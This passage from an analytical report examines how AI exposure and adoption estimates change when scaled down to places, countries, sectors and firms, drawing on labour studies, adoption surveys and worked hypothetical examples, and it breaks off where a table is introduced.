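A place's rank can change when the government redraws its boundaries, even if local jobs stay the same. Suppose a metro area consists of one county with 100,000 jobs and an exposure of 0.45. If the government adds a neighboring county with 25,000 jobs and an exposure of 0.30, the metro's average falls to 0.42. On a list as tightly packed as Indeed's, that three-point drop could move it past a large share of the other metros. Official boundaries change from time to time, so anyone comparing maps from different years has to check that the areas are the same.

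Small areas also tend to have more extreme scores. Sartor and colleagues found that the most extreme scores for robots came from small rural counties, where a single industry can dominate. These counties often cover a lot of land, so they stand out on a map even though few people work there. As an alternative, the researchers drew a map with one dot for every 250,000 workers, which gives Texas 34 dots and Wyoming one.

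It also matters whether a map counts people where they work or where they live. OEWS counts jobs at the workplace, while the tract data that Wang and colleagues used count people at home. Suppose a city county has 80,000 office jobs with a score of 0.5 and 20,000 service jobs with a score of 0.2, and a suburban county has 20,000 service jobs of the same kind. If 60,000 of the office workers live in the suburban county and everyone else lives where they work, the ranking reverses:

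| Workers counted | City county | Suburban county |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| At home | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. A city estimating how many offices might empty out needs the workplace figures, while a college deciding where to offer retraining needs to know where the workers live.

Wang and colleagues took a national projection that employment of claims adjusters would fall by 3.1% by 2032 and applied it to every tract. Around New York and Philadelphia, the resulting map shows the greatest losses in the outer suburbs, where the method estimates that claims adjusters live. Many of their jobs may be in the city, so a reader could mistake a map of workers' homes for a map of where jobs would be lost.

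Commuting zones avoid most of this problem, but they average city and suburb together, which makes the differences between places on the map even smaller.

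## Whether an occupation is the same work everywhere

People in the same occupation often do different tasks, which economists call within-occupation variation. This conflicts with the third premise of the argument for local figures, that people in the same occupation do much the same work everywhere.

Suppose bookkeepers have a national score of 0.6, meaning that AI could speed up tasks that take 60% of their time. Two towns each have 100 bookkeepers:

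| | Headquarters town | Market town |
|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices and matching payments | 80% of time | 40% of time |
| Counting stock and serving customers | 20% of time | 60% of time |
| True score | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score on the map | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average across the two towns is right, but the map is wrong about each town. If the map counts workers who score above 0.5, it shows 100 exposed bookkeepers in each town, even though the market town has none.

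The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average is true of each member. A forecaster makes this mistake by applying a national average to one town, and a reader can repeat it by applying the town's average to a single bookkeeper.

### How much a job title explains

Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, used a survey of American workers to measure how work differs within the same occupation. They had full answers from 1,333 people in 241 detailed occupations. They scored each worker on abstract tasks using questions about long documents, advanced math, hard problems and supervising others, and used other questions to score routine and manual tasks.

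The table shows how much of the variation between workers each set of facts explains. The personal traits are education, experience, language, race and sex.

| Type of task | Occupation alone | Personal traits alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 53% | 21% | 55% |
| Routine | 48% | 16% | 49% |
| Manual | 62% | 25% | 65% |

The best defense of occupation scores is that a job title explains about half of the differences in what people do at work, and adding personal traits explains little more. Autor and Handel call occupation the "dominant measurable predictor" of job tasks.

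The figures for occupation are somewhat too high because the survey has an average of only five or six workers per occupation. Sorting the 1,333 workers into 241 groups at random would "explain" about 18% of the variation. A standard correction for this lowers the shares to about 43%, 36% and 54%.

Survey error, by contrast, can create differences that don't exist, as when two bookkeepers do identical work but one misjudges how often she solves hard problems. Industrial psychologists tend to treat all variation within an occupation as this kind of error. Autor and Handel tested this using wages and found that, among people in the same occupation, those one standard deviation higher on abstract tasks earned about 7% more, and those one standard deviation higher on manual tasks earned about 14% less. Pure error would not predict pay, so at least some of the differences are probably real.

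Occupations also change over time. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) found that most of the change in American job tasks between 2005 and 2015 happened within occupations, rather than because some occupations grew and others shrank. An occupation's score can therefore go out of date even if AI stays the same.

### From 47% to 9%

The best-known dispute over how much work varies within an occupation is about a 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They gave each occupation a single probability, so everyone in a high-risk occupation counted as high-risk.

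Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used data on individual workers' tasks and found that only 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. The figure for the United States was also 9%, according to OnLabor's *New OECD study finds lower job threat from robots*. The researchers explained that many people in supposedly high-risk occupations spend a substantial part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate.

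The cutoff can cause much of such a drop. Suppose the cutoff for high risk is 0.70 and bookkeepers score 0.75 on average. A forecaster who scores whole occupations puts all 1,000 bookkeepers in a county at high risk. But perhaps 400 of them do almost nothing but ledger work and score 0.90, while the other 600 also advise clients and score 0.65. The average is still 0.75, but only 400 bookkeepers are above the cutoff.

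Using individual data can also raise the count. If the occupation's average were 0.65, the forecaster would have counted nobody, so any change would have been an increase. The size of the fall from 47% to 9% is therefore partly a result of how the two studies turned tasks into risk.

A later OECD study also looked at tasks within jobs and got a figure between the two. According to a press account published by the Center for Jobs, it found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation, and another 32% had a chance of 50% to 70%. Lowering the cutoff from 70% to 50% would have raised the study's figure to 46%, close to Frey and Osborne's. None of these studies settled how many jobs would be lost, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the widespread losses feared in the 2010s had not appeared by 2025.

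Washington State's count of exposed jobs has the same weakness. A map of average scores avoids it only if the differences between workers average out within each town.

### Whether the differences cancel out

The error that this premise adds to a town's average exposure is:

error = sum of (occupation's share of local jobs × (national score − true local average for that occupation))

If workers differ from the national score at random, the local average gets closer to it as the number of workers grows. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between individual bookkeepers, the typical error in the average for *n* of them is 0.2 / √*n*:

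| Bookkeepers | Typical error if differences are random | Error if all of them score 0.1 below the national figure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 at one firm | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 in a town | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 in a large metro | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Random differences therefore hardly matter for a metro, but they can make a figure for one small firm useless. Differences that an area's employers share, such as old software, don't shrink as more employers are included.

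In the United States, some of the variation follows city size. In *The Geography of Job Tasks*, Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024) analyzed the text of 6.3 million online job ads from 2012 to 2017. They counted words related to different types of tasks and compared the counts between the most and least populous tenths of commuting zones. Then they checked how much of each gap remained within detailed occupations.

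| What the ads mention | Largest compared with smallest labor markets | Share of the gap that remains within occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic tasks | 0.30 standard deviations more | 16% |
| Interactive tasks, such as managing or negotiating | 0.24 standard deviations more | 26% |
| Routine manual tasks | 0.18 standard deviations less | 53% |
| Software and other technologies | About 1.5 times as many mentions | 12% |

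The mix of jobs accounts for most of the difference between big and small places in analytic work and technology, but only about half in routine manual work. The researchers expect food preparation workers to do much the same thing in Ann Arbor as in Philadelphia, while a financial analyst in Lincoln, Nebraska, may have a very different job from one in New York.

Differences within occupations mostly add to the gaps created by the job mix. Large cities have more analysts, and those analysts also do more analysis. This suggests that exposure maps slightly understate the gap between large and small places but usually rank them correctly. If AI exposure varied like analytic work, the job mix would capture 84% of the true gap, so a 10-point gap on the map would mean a true gap of about 12 points. This is only a rough guide, because the study measured tasks in job ads, not exposure to AI.

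Tasks within an occupation vary with workers' education and language as well as with city size. In Autor and Handel's survey, college graduates scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on manual tasks than high school graduates with similar traits in the same occupation. Workers who took the survey in Spanish scored 0.61 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks than similar workers who took it in English. College graduates and Spanish speakers make up much larger shares of the workforce in some metros than in others, so these differences won't cancel out in metro averages either.

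The assumption that an occupation is the same work everywhere is good enough for comparing Seattle with Yakima, but a small difference in how employers organize work could reverse the order of two metros that differ by only a point on the map. The assumption is weakest for a single company, which may have only a few people in each occupation, all with the same managers and software.

### American scores in other countries

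Using American scores abroad is the hardest test of the premise. Many international studies apply scores built on O\*NET to another country's job mix, which assumes that an accountant in Nairobi does the same work as one in Chicago.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, replaced that assumption with survey data from 53 countries:

1. They started from Felten's index, which scores occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what AI can do.
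2. Using American survey answers, they estimated how 18 questions about daily work, such as how often someone uses spreadsheets or reads manuals, relate to those abilities.
3. They applied the same relationships to workers' answers in the other countries.

In the United States, the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the original index across broad occupations, so the survey questions are a good substitute for it. The results changed considerably abroad. Average exposure in the poorest countries studied was about 0.5 US standard deviations below the US level with fixed scores and 0.8 below with scores based on local tasks, so the fixed scores understated the gap by more than a third.

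Lewandowski and his coauthors then attributed 78% of the variation between countries to different tasks within occupations and 31% to different job mixes. The remaining −9% is an overlap, which arises because the occupations that fall furthest below American exposure levels also tend to employ fewer people in poorer countries.

The 78% figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), put the share for task content at about 47%. The study also uses broad occupation groups, one of which includes both accountants and marketing specialists. If a poor country has more of one and fewer of the other, this counts as a difference in tasks, though with narrower groups it would count as a difference in job mix.

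Exposure to AI differs most between rich and poor countries for managers, professionals and technicians, while clerical workers have the highest exposure almost everywhere. In most versions of the analysis, computer use explains more of the variation between countries than any other factor. People in the same occupation also tend to be more exposed if they work in industries where most workers use computers, so exposure within an occupation seems to vary with sector as well as national income.

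American O\*NET scores work much better in rich countries. *Global distribution of non routine work* (Lewandowski, 2022) cites research that found high correlations between O\*NET and national skill surveys in some OECD countries.

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) found a similar divide with a different method. They had a language model judge 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 countries, asking whether existing technology could realistically take over or lighten a meaningful part of the work there. They counted robots and simple rule-based software as existing technology, along with AI.

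| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks exposed by the US rating but not by the local one | 6.7% | 43.2% |
| Typical correlation with the US ranking of occupations | 0.95 | 0.76 |

These figures partly measure how practical the technology is in each place, as well as differences in the work itself. A clerk in a poor country may do exactly what an American clerk does, but on paper, in an office with unreliable internet. Garg and colleagues would count the task as unexposed because the technology isn't practical there.

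A language model's ratings might also reflect stereotypes about poor countries, so the ratings were tested on countries left out when the predictions were fitted. In 11 of 12 countries, country-specific ratings were better than fixed industry scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was. They reduced the error by 12.6% overall, an added value of about 0.13 in the terms of climate downscaling. In a separate test on European firms, the ratings improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23 countries, even though the baseline already included measures of each country's readiness for AI. But the ratings were almost unrelated to differences between countries in how much people used Claude for a particular task. The relation was clearer for broader work activities, so the country adjustments are probably more reliable for types of work than for single tasks.

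### Adjusting for local tasks and laws

The ILO's global index gives an occupation the same score in every country. Using these scores, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones. The true gap is wider if Lewandowski and colleagues are right that fixed scores overstate exposure in poorer countries. They mention that a 2024 study of Latin America by ILO and World Bank researchers adjusted exposure for workers' expected access to computers. This adjustment removes one source of error, but people with computers may still do different tasks in different countries, and the scores leave out local law.

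OpenAI tried to account for law and other institutions when it extended its American jobs framework to the European Union. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, sorts occupations as follows:

1. If AI could do less than half of an occupation's work, it goes into "less immediate change."
2. For the rest, a model estimates what happens to employment when AI makes the exposed tasks 10% more productive. This includes both the labor saved and any extra demand from lower prices. If employment rises, the occupation "may grow with AI."
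3. If employment doesn't rise, the occupation will "reorganize" if it still needs a human for physical, legal or relational reasons, or if the estimated loss is no more than 0.5%.
4. All other occupations have "higher automation potential."

Employment of travel agents may grow with AI under these rules, because cheaper trip planning could attract many new customers. Customer service representatives are in the group with higher automation potential, which makes up 14% of employment in the EU and 18% in the United States.

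Richmond attributes the lower European share to the job mix. That may be largely right, but the report also re-estimated demand and the need for humans in Europe, so the two totals alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the job mix and how much from the new estimates.

Very little of the framework varies from one EU country to another:

| Ingredient | Source | Differs between EU countries? |
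|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could do | American O\*NET occupations matched to European ones | No |
| Need for a human | Model estimate for Europe as a whole | No |
| Effect of lower prices on demand | Model estimate for Europe as a whole | No |
| Mix of detailed occupations within each broad group | Employment in the matched American occupations | No |
| Number of workers in each broad group | Eurostat, the EU's statistics office | Yes |

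OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026) treats an occupation as the same work in every country. If one country requires a lawyer to handle every house sale and another lets an unlicensed agent do it, the framework still treats lawyers in both countries alike, and agents too. Germany has 17% of employment in the group with higher automation potential and Latvia has 9%. That difference comes entirely from how many people work in each broad occupational group. The paper emphasizes that licensing systems and local institutions shape work, but its country figures don't show how the effects of German and Latvian rules differ.

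American and European occupations also match loosely. Of the 4,210 links between them, only 498 are exact, and nearly half are "broad" matches, which get the lowest weight.

Richmond tested one of the borrowed inputs, the modeled mix of detailed occupations. Replacing it with Finland's actual mix changed no group's share by more than 0.85 percentage points, so using the modeled mix seems safe, at least for Finland. The test did not check whether Finns in those occupations do the same tasks as Americans. OpenAI checked its American categories against real AI use but did not do so for Europe, although Garg and colleagues' test with European firms suggests that suitable data exist.

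## Adoption by place, sector and firm

The gap between exposure and adoption is the work that AI could speed up but people still do without it. A forecaster who gives every place the same adoption rate assumes that this gap is equally large everywhere. That assumption is the fourth premise of the argument for local figures.

Even a local adoption rate can give the wrong answer when multiplied by average exposure, because adoption can differ between occupations. Suppose a town has 60 office clerks with an exposure score of 0.6 and 40 builders with a score of 0.1, so average exposure is 0.40. Thirty of the clerks use AI for everything it can speed up, and none of the builders use it. Multiplying 30% adoption by 0.40 gives 0.12, but because all the users are clerks, AI actually speeds up 30 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.18 of the town's work. Forecasters need local adoption rates for each occupation to calculate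 this correctly, but the regular surveys mostly cover firms or residents.

### What each source counts

Adoption figures published in 2026 range from under a fifth to more than two-thirds, mainly because researchers count different things.

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An earlier change in the survey question raised the reported share by about as much. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it began asking about AI used in any business function, the share jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*.

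In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new wording seems to have made little difference to the rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first after it.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on corporate spending through the payments company Ramp. That is twice the Census rate, even though it misses free tools and AI features inside other software, so Ramp's customers are probably keener on new technology than most firms.

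*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so a firm that uses AI may not use it for much of its work.

Other sources count people. In a household survey, the share of American workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product for any purpose, including homework. Anthropic's *Economic Index* divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a state with 2% of the working-age population and 3% of the use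 would score 1.5.

| Source | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0%, November 2026 |
| Ramp payment records | Businesses that paid for AI | Over 50%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69%, published in 2026 |
| Household survey | US workers who use generative AI for work | 41%, November 2025 |
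| Microsoft | US residents aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI | 33.0%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude use relative to working-age population | An index, not a percentage |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* notes that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and that the reverse also happens. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms.

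### Countries, states and counties

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that AI use rises strongly with GDP across 147 economies. Exposure also rises with national income, so an exposure score would correctly predict higher AI use in rich countries than in poor ones.

It is much less helpful for comparing rich countries with each other. In the second quarter of 2026, 64.3% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 40.6% in South Korea, 33.0% in the United States and 24.7% in Japan, according to Microsoft figures reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). All four countries have many office workers, and differences in job mix are unlikely to explain why use in Singapore is more than two and a half times as high as in Japan.

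Some of the country figures contain no local information. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data get a regional average.

Microsoft estimates that AI use is highest in Maryland, at 36.3%, followed by Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). The national figure is 31.3%. California, Massachusetts and New York, which Brookings placed among the most exposed states in 2026, are not in the top five. Utah ranks high on both use and the exposure index of Chopra and colleagues. Use and exposure also differ across metros. Among the 35 largest, Washington has the highest use, and use is also high in Dallas and Houston, although neither is in the top ten on Indeed's exposure list.

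The mismatch between AI exposure and AI use is clearest when urban and rural counties are compared. On the 2025 Brookings map, average exposure was 35% in the most urban counties and 30% in rural ones. Microsoft estimates that 32.9% of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, but only 16.2% in rural ones. If use were proportional to exposure, the rural figure would be about 28% (32.9 × 30 / 35), so exposure would account for less than 5 points of the 16.7-point gap in use. The comparison is rough because the two sources define urban and rural differently and Microsoft's figures include people who don't work. But a forecaster who assumes that AI adoption in exposed jobs is the same everywhere would probably overstate how much AI is changing rural work today.

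#### A modeled map of use

The county figures are themselves downscaled. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with anonymized records of which Microsoft users opened AI services, mostly on desktop and laptop computers. Many counties had too few users for a reliable figure, so the paper's model combines each county's own data with the rates in neighboring counties, a statewide effect, and the rate expected from the county's age structure and urban or rural character. New York County's estimate comes largely from its own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, depends almost entirely on its neighbors, age structure and rural location.

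The researchers then adjusted the results for access to computers, phones and broadband, and scaled them to match the national total. They used a simpler calculation for 268 of the 3,143 counties because the data looked unreliable.

To test the model, they removed one state at a time and predicted AI use in its larger counties from national patterns. These predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates. This tests only consistency, because nobody has independent county figures for AI use to compare with either version. In another test, they left out groups of neighboring counties in the five largest states. Adding the spatial part of the model reduced the error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania, but did not help in Texas or New York.

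The way the model works limits what the map can show about the causes of adoption. Use is higher in counties with more young adults, for example, but the model filled in missing data for small counties using an assumed relationship between age and use. The finding is more convincing for counties with plenty of their own data.

College towns have by far the highest rates. Fortune (2026) reports 73.7% for Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, and 67.9% for Harrisonburg, home of James Madison University. Many of those users are presumably students, so the adoption rate among Williamsburg's employers could be very different from 73.7%.

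#### What else predicts local adoption

After allowing for age, income and how urban a county is, Misra and colleagues found more AI use in counties with larger shares of employment in professional services, information, finance and health care, and less in those with more manufacturing, farming, construction or mining.

*Local Heterogeneity in Artificial Intelligence Jobs Over Time and Space* (Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues, 2025) examines the share of job ads that mention AI skills in each US county from 2014 to 2023, comparing changes within counties after allowing for national trends. Tight labor markets, with many vacancies for each unemployed worker, had the strongest clear link with AI hiring. This link was about one and a half times as strong as the one for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. Technical degrees and patents had weaker positive links, and manufacturing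 had a negative one.

Together, these characteristics explained only about 6% of the variation that remained after the researchers allowed for permanent differences between counties and for national trends. A county's growth in AI ads from 2014 to 2018 also barely predicted its growth from 2018 to 2023 (the correlation was −0.12). The highest average share of AI ads, 10%, was in Slope County, North Dakota, which has so few people that a handful of ads could produce that figure. The study measures demand for workers with AI skills, mostly before ChatGPT, so it is indirect evidence about offices that now use chatbots.

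Differences in use between states may be shrinking. The five leading states' share of per-person Claude use fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026, according to Greg's *How AI is Reshaping the Economy*. If per-person use were equal in every state, the share would be about 10%. A forecaster who applies today's adoption gaps to 2030 should therefore consider whether the slower states will catch up.

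### Sectors and firm sizes

Exposure is a better guide to which sectors use AI most and least. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that in early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Information and finance also have the highest adoption in Ramp's payment records, while construction and the hotel and restaurant sector have the lowest.

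The middle of the ranking is less certain. In Ramp's records, manufacturing and retail are ahead of health care, but in the Census survey, health care is above the national average and retail is below it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that manufacturing is in the lower half of sectors in the Census data. Its sector chart uses national rates, so it shows which North Carolina industries would adopt AI if they behaved like the same industries nationwide.

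Exposure and adoption diverge most clearly in health care. Indeed Hiring Lab lists it with manufacturing and retail as the work that generative AI is furthest from transforming. Yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all firms. This may be partly because the survey counts whole firms, while an exposure score averages over all the staff. A clinic counts as a user if its receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot, even if none of its nurses use AI.

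AI use also varies widely within health care. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. A forecaster who applied the health care average to a town with several nursing homes and no hospital would probably overstate adoption there.

Large firms use AI more, although the smallest firms don't have the lowest rate. Willison's analysis of the Census data gives these averages over the six surveys up to October 4, 2026:

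| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

An exposure map does not account for firm size, so a town with one large insurer can get the same score as a town with many small agencies.

Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. In the winter of 2025–26, 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A local adoption rate therefore overstates the share of exposed work that people do with AI.

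### Exposure scores for single firms

Researchers can calculate a firm's exposure the same way as a town's, by averaging occupation scores over its staff. The difficulty is finding out who works there. Researchers can collect the job titles that people give in their online professional profiles, or use the company's job postings.

Profiles probably cover some kinds of workers better than others. Suppose a distributor has 100 office workers with an exposure score of 0.6 and 300 warehouse workers with a score of 0.1. Its true exposure is (100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.1) / 400, or about 0.23. If 90% of the office workers but only 30% of the warehouse workers have profiles, the researcher finds 90 of each and calculates an exposure of 0.35. Weighting each occupation by its typical share of the industry's workforce would help, but it would also make the distributor look more like its competitors than it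 is.

As with Indeed's map, postings leave out jobs that a company isn't trying to fill. If the distributor has already automated its invoicing, it no longer advertises for invoice clerks, so its measured exposure falls just when AI is having an effect. Neither method captures differences in what people with the same job title do.

Even a perfect exposure score would leave much of a firm's AI use unexplained. Very large firms in information, professional services and finance have about as much exposed office work as any group of firms, but only 50% to 60% of them used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger and more productive firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that commercially successful firms use AI more broadly, though this may be because success gives firms the money to adopt AI, not because AI makes them successful.

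Law and regulation can also limit AI adoption. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize exposure measures for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how quickly firms adopt AI. Health care has strict rules on private records but above-average adoption, so regulation may have more effect on which tasks firms use AI for than on whether they use it.

Firms' stated plans predict AI adoption reasonably well over a short period. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption in June was close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that adoption would rise from 18% to 22% within six months. It averaged about 21% from mid-May to late July. The plans were off by about 1 percentage point, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 3, so using the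 plans cut the error by about two-thirds. These are national averages, and individual firms may predict their own behavior less accurately.

### Why equally exposed firms can hire or cut

Whether a firm that adopts AI needs more or fewer workers depends heavily on demand for what it sells. If output per worker rises, the firm can make the same amount with fewer people. But it can also lower its prices, and customers may then buy more:

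workers after = workers before × (1 + growth in sales volume) / (1 + growth in output per worker)

Two hypothetical firms have 100 workers each. One builds simple apps for small businesses, and the other runs payroll for local employers. They have the same exposure to AI and use it to the same extent, and output per worker rises by 25% at both. Labor is their only cost, so the cost of each app or payslip falls by 20%, and both firms pass the saving on to customers.

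| | App builder | Payroll firm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before | 100 | 100 |
| Output per worker | +25% | +25% |
| Price | −20% | −20% |
| Sales volume | +50% | +5% |
| Workers after | 120 | 84 |

Many small businesses that could not afford an app now order one, so the app builder hires 20 people. Employers don't need more payslips when the price falls, so the payroll firm cuts 16 jobs. Each firm's sales have to grow by 25% to keep its employment steady. If either firm kept its old prices and took the savings as profit, its sales would probably not grow, and it would need only 80 workers.

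The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect an outcome closer to the payroll firm's. They predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. By the formula, employment would then fall by about 0.6%, close to the 0.7% fall they predict. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Customers can also use AI to do the work themselves. On online freelancing platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. A freelance translator who works faster with AI gains little if former clients have stopped hiring translators. An exposure score doesn't distinguish between workers using AI and customers using it instead of hiring them.

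### What happened at firms that adopted AI

AI has produced large productivity gains in experiments but so far only small changes in employment at most firms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally less in studies of ordinary AI rollouts. They also found that traditional companies often make few changes to how they organize work, even when individual employees become more productive.

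The same September 2025 review reports different results by country. In Denmark, the economic effects were smaller than 1%. In the United States, several studies found weaker demand for inexperienced workers, and the review reports a 13% reduction for those aged 22 to 25. A firm can hire fewer inexperienced workers without laying anyone off, so its total employment may hardly change at first.

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. Tabarrok gives the answers:

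| Period | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Adoption rose considerably between the two surveys, but reports of job changes did not become more common. Answers were similar across firm sizes. But the surveys count firms rather than jobs, so a company that cut 5,000 people has the same weight as one that cut a single clerk. Managers may also not know whether a vacancy stayed empty because of AI or weak sales. Yotzov and colleagues got a similar result over a longer period, three years, with nine in ten executives reporting no effect on employment or productivity.

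How a firm uses AI may matter more for job cuts than whether it uses it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more business functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with cuts once the researchers controlled for these two factors. This fits the idea that companies cut staff when they redesign a whole process rather than when individual workers do their tasks faster. But a company already planning to cut costs might also invest more in AI, so the link doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts.

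Comparing adopters with other firms can also hide job losses across a sector, because adopters may hire more as they take customers from rivals. Suppose two app builders have 100 workers each and their market doesn't grow. One adopts AI, raises output per worker by 25% and takes half of its rival's customers. With sales up by 50%, it needs 120 workers, and the rival needs only 50. A study would find that the AI user grew, although employment at the two firms together fell from 200 to 170.

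### When averaging over firms helps

A sector's exposure is not enough to determine whether a particular firm uses AI. Even in the information sector, where about 40% of firms use AI, the best guess for a randomly chosen firm is that it doesn't. The best guess for a retailer is the same, so knowing the sector only changes how confident we can be in that guess.

Sector is much more useful for forecasting AI use across a large group of firms. If each information firm has a 40% chance of using AI, independently of the others, the actual share typically differs from 40% by 15 percentage points among 10 firms, 5 points among 100 and half a point among 10,000. The gap between information and retail is about 26 points, so a forecaster could expect the two sectors to keep the same ranking in any metro with 100 firms in each.

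Employment in a town may depend on very few firms. If one insurer with 1,000 workers provides all the insurance jobs, the share of the town's insurance workers at a firm that uses AI will be either zero or 100%, even though the adoption rate for large firms is 40.7%. If those jobs were spread across 50 agencies of 20 people each, the national rate of 23.8% for firms of that size would be a reasonable estimate. Local figures are therefore least reliable in places with a dominant employer, where one company's decision can matter more than everything in the exposure score, and a forecaster would learn more by asking the company directly.

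As with differences between workers, averaging across firms doesn't remove the effect of anything they have in common, such as a rule that stops all insurers from using AI to settle claims. Demand can also be shared. Ten thousand payroll firms facing steady demand for payslips would tend to cut staff, while ten thousand app builders facing fast-growing demand would tend to hire, even if both groups were equally exposed to AI and adopted it equally.

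Exposure scores predict adoption reasonably well when a forecaster compares office-based sectors with manual ones, or rich countries with poor ones. They predict it weakly when places or sectors have similar scores, and poorly for a single firm. A sector's adoption rate is easier to predict than a firm's because it averages over many firms, but whether the sector's employment grows or shrinks still depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

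## From exposure to job losses

A forecast of job losses needs a rule for converting AI's effect on tasks into a change in employment. Recent experience with AI doesn't yet supply a good one because, as Equitable Growth points out, most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI's effect from everything else in the economy. Forecasters therefore take the rule from earlier technologies. The fifth premise of the argument for local figures is that this rule will still hold for AI.

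The American AI Jobs Risk Index, which Digital Planet released in March 2026, is a good test of this premise because it describes its baseline calculation step by step. It estimates that 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs are at risk within two to five years. The index also includes exposure scores, such as 0.50 for Abilene, but it calculates job losses without them, based on what people use chatbots for.

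### From chatbot use to automated tasks

Digital Planet's researchers group tasks into broader activities and estimate how far AI will automate each one:

1. They use data on conversations with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to estimate how often people hand an activity over to AI.
2. They divide this by how often American workers do the activity. Something that is rare at work but common in chatbot conversations gets a high score.
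3. They assume that the highest-scoring activity is already 25% automated and scale the others in proportion. An activity with a tenth of the top score starts at 2.5%.
4. They move every activity forward by 5 units along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100%.

The data determine the order of the activities, but the 25% and the 5 units are the researchers' own choices.

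Moving along a logistic curve multiplies the odds of automation:

odds = automated share / share people still do

odds after = odds before × e^advance

An advance of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148. A task that is 1% automated has odds of 1/99, so this advance raises its odds to about 1.5, making it 60% automated. An advance of 3 multiplies the odds by only about 20 and takes the same task to 17%.

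The table applies this to the invented claims clerk from the discussion of exposure scores, with made-up starting levels:

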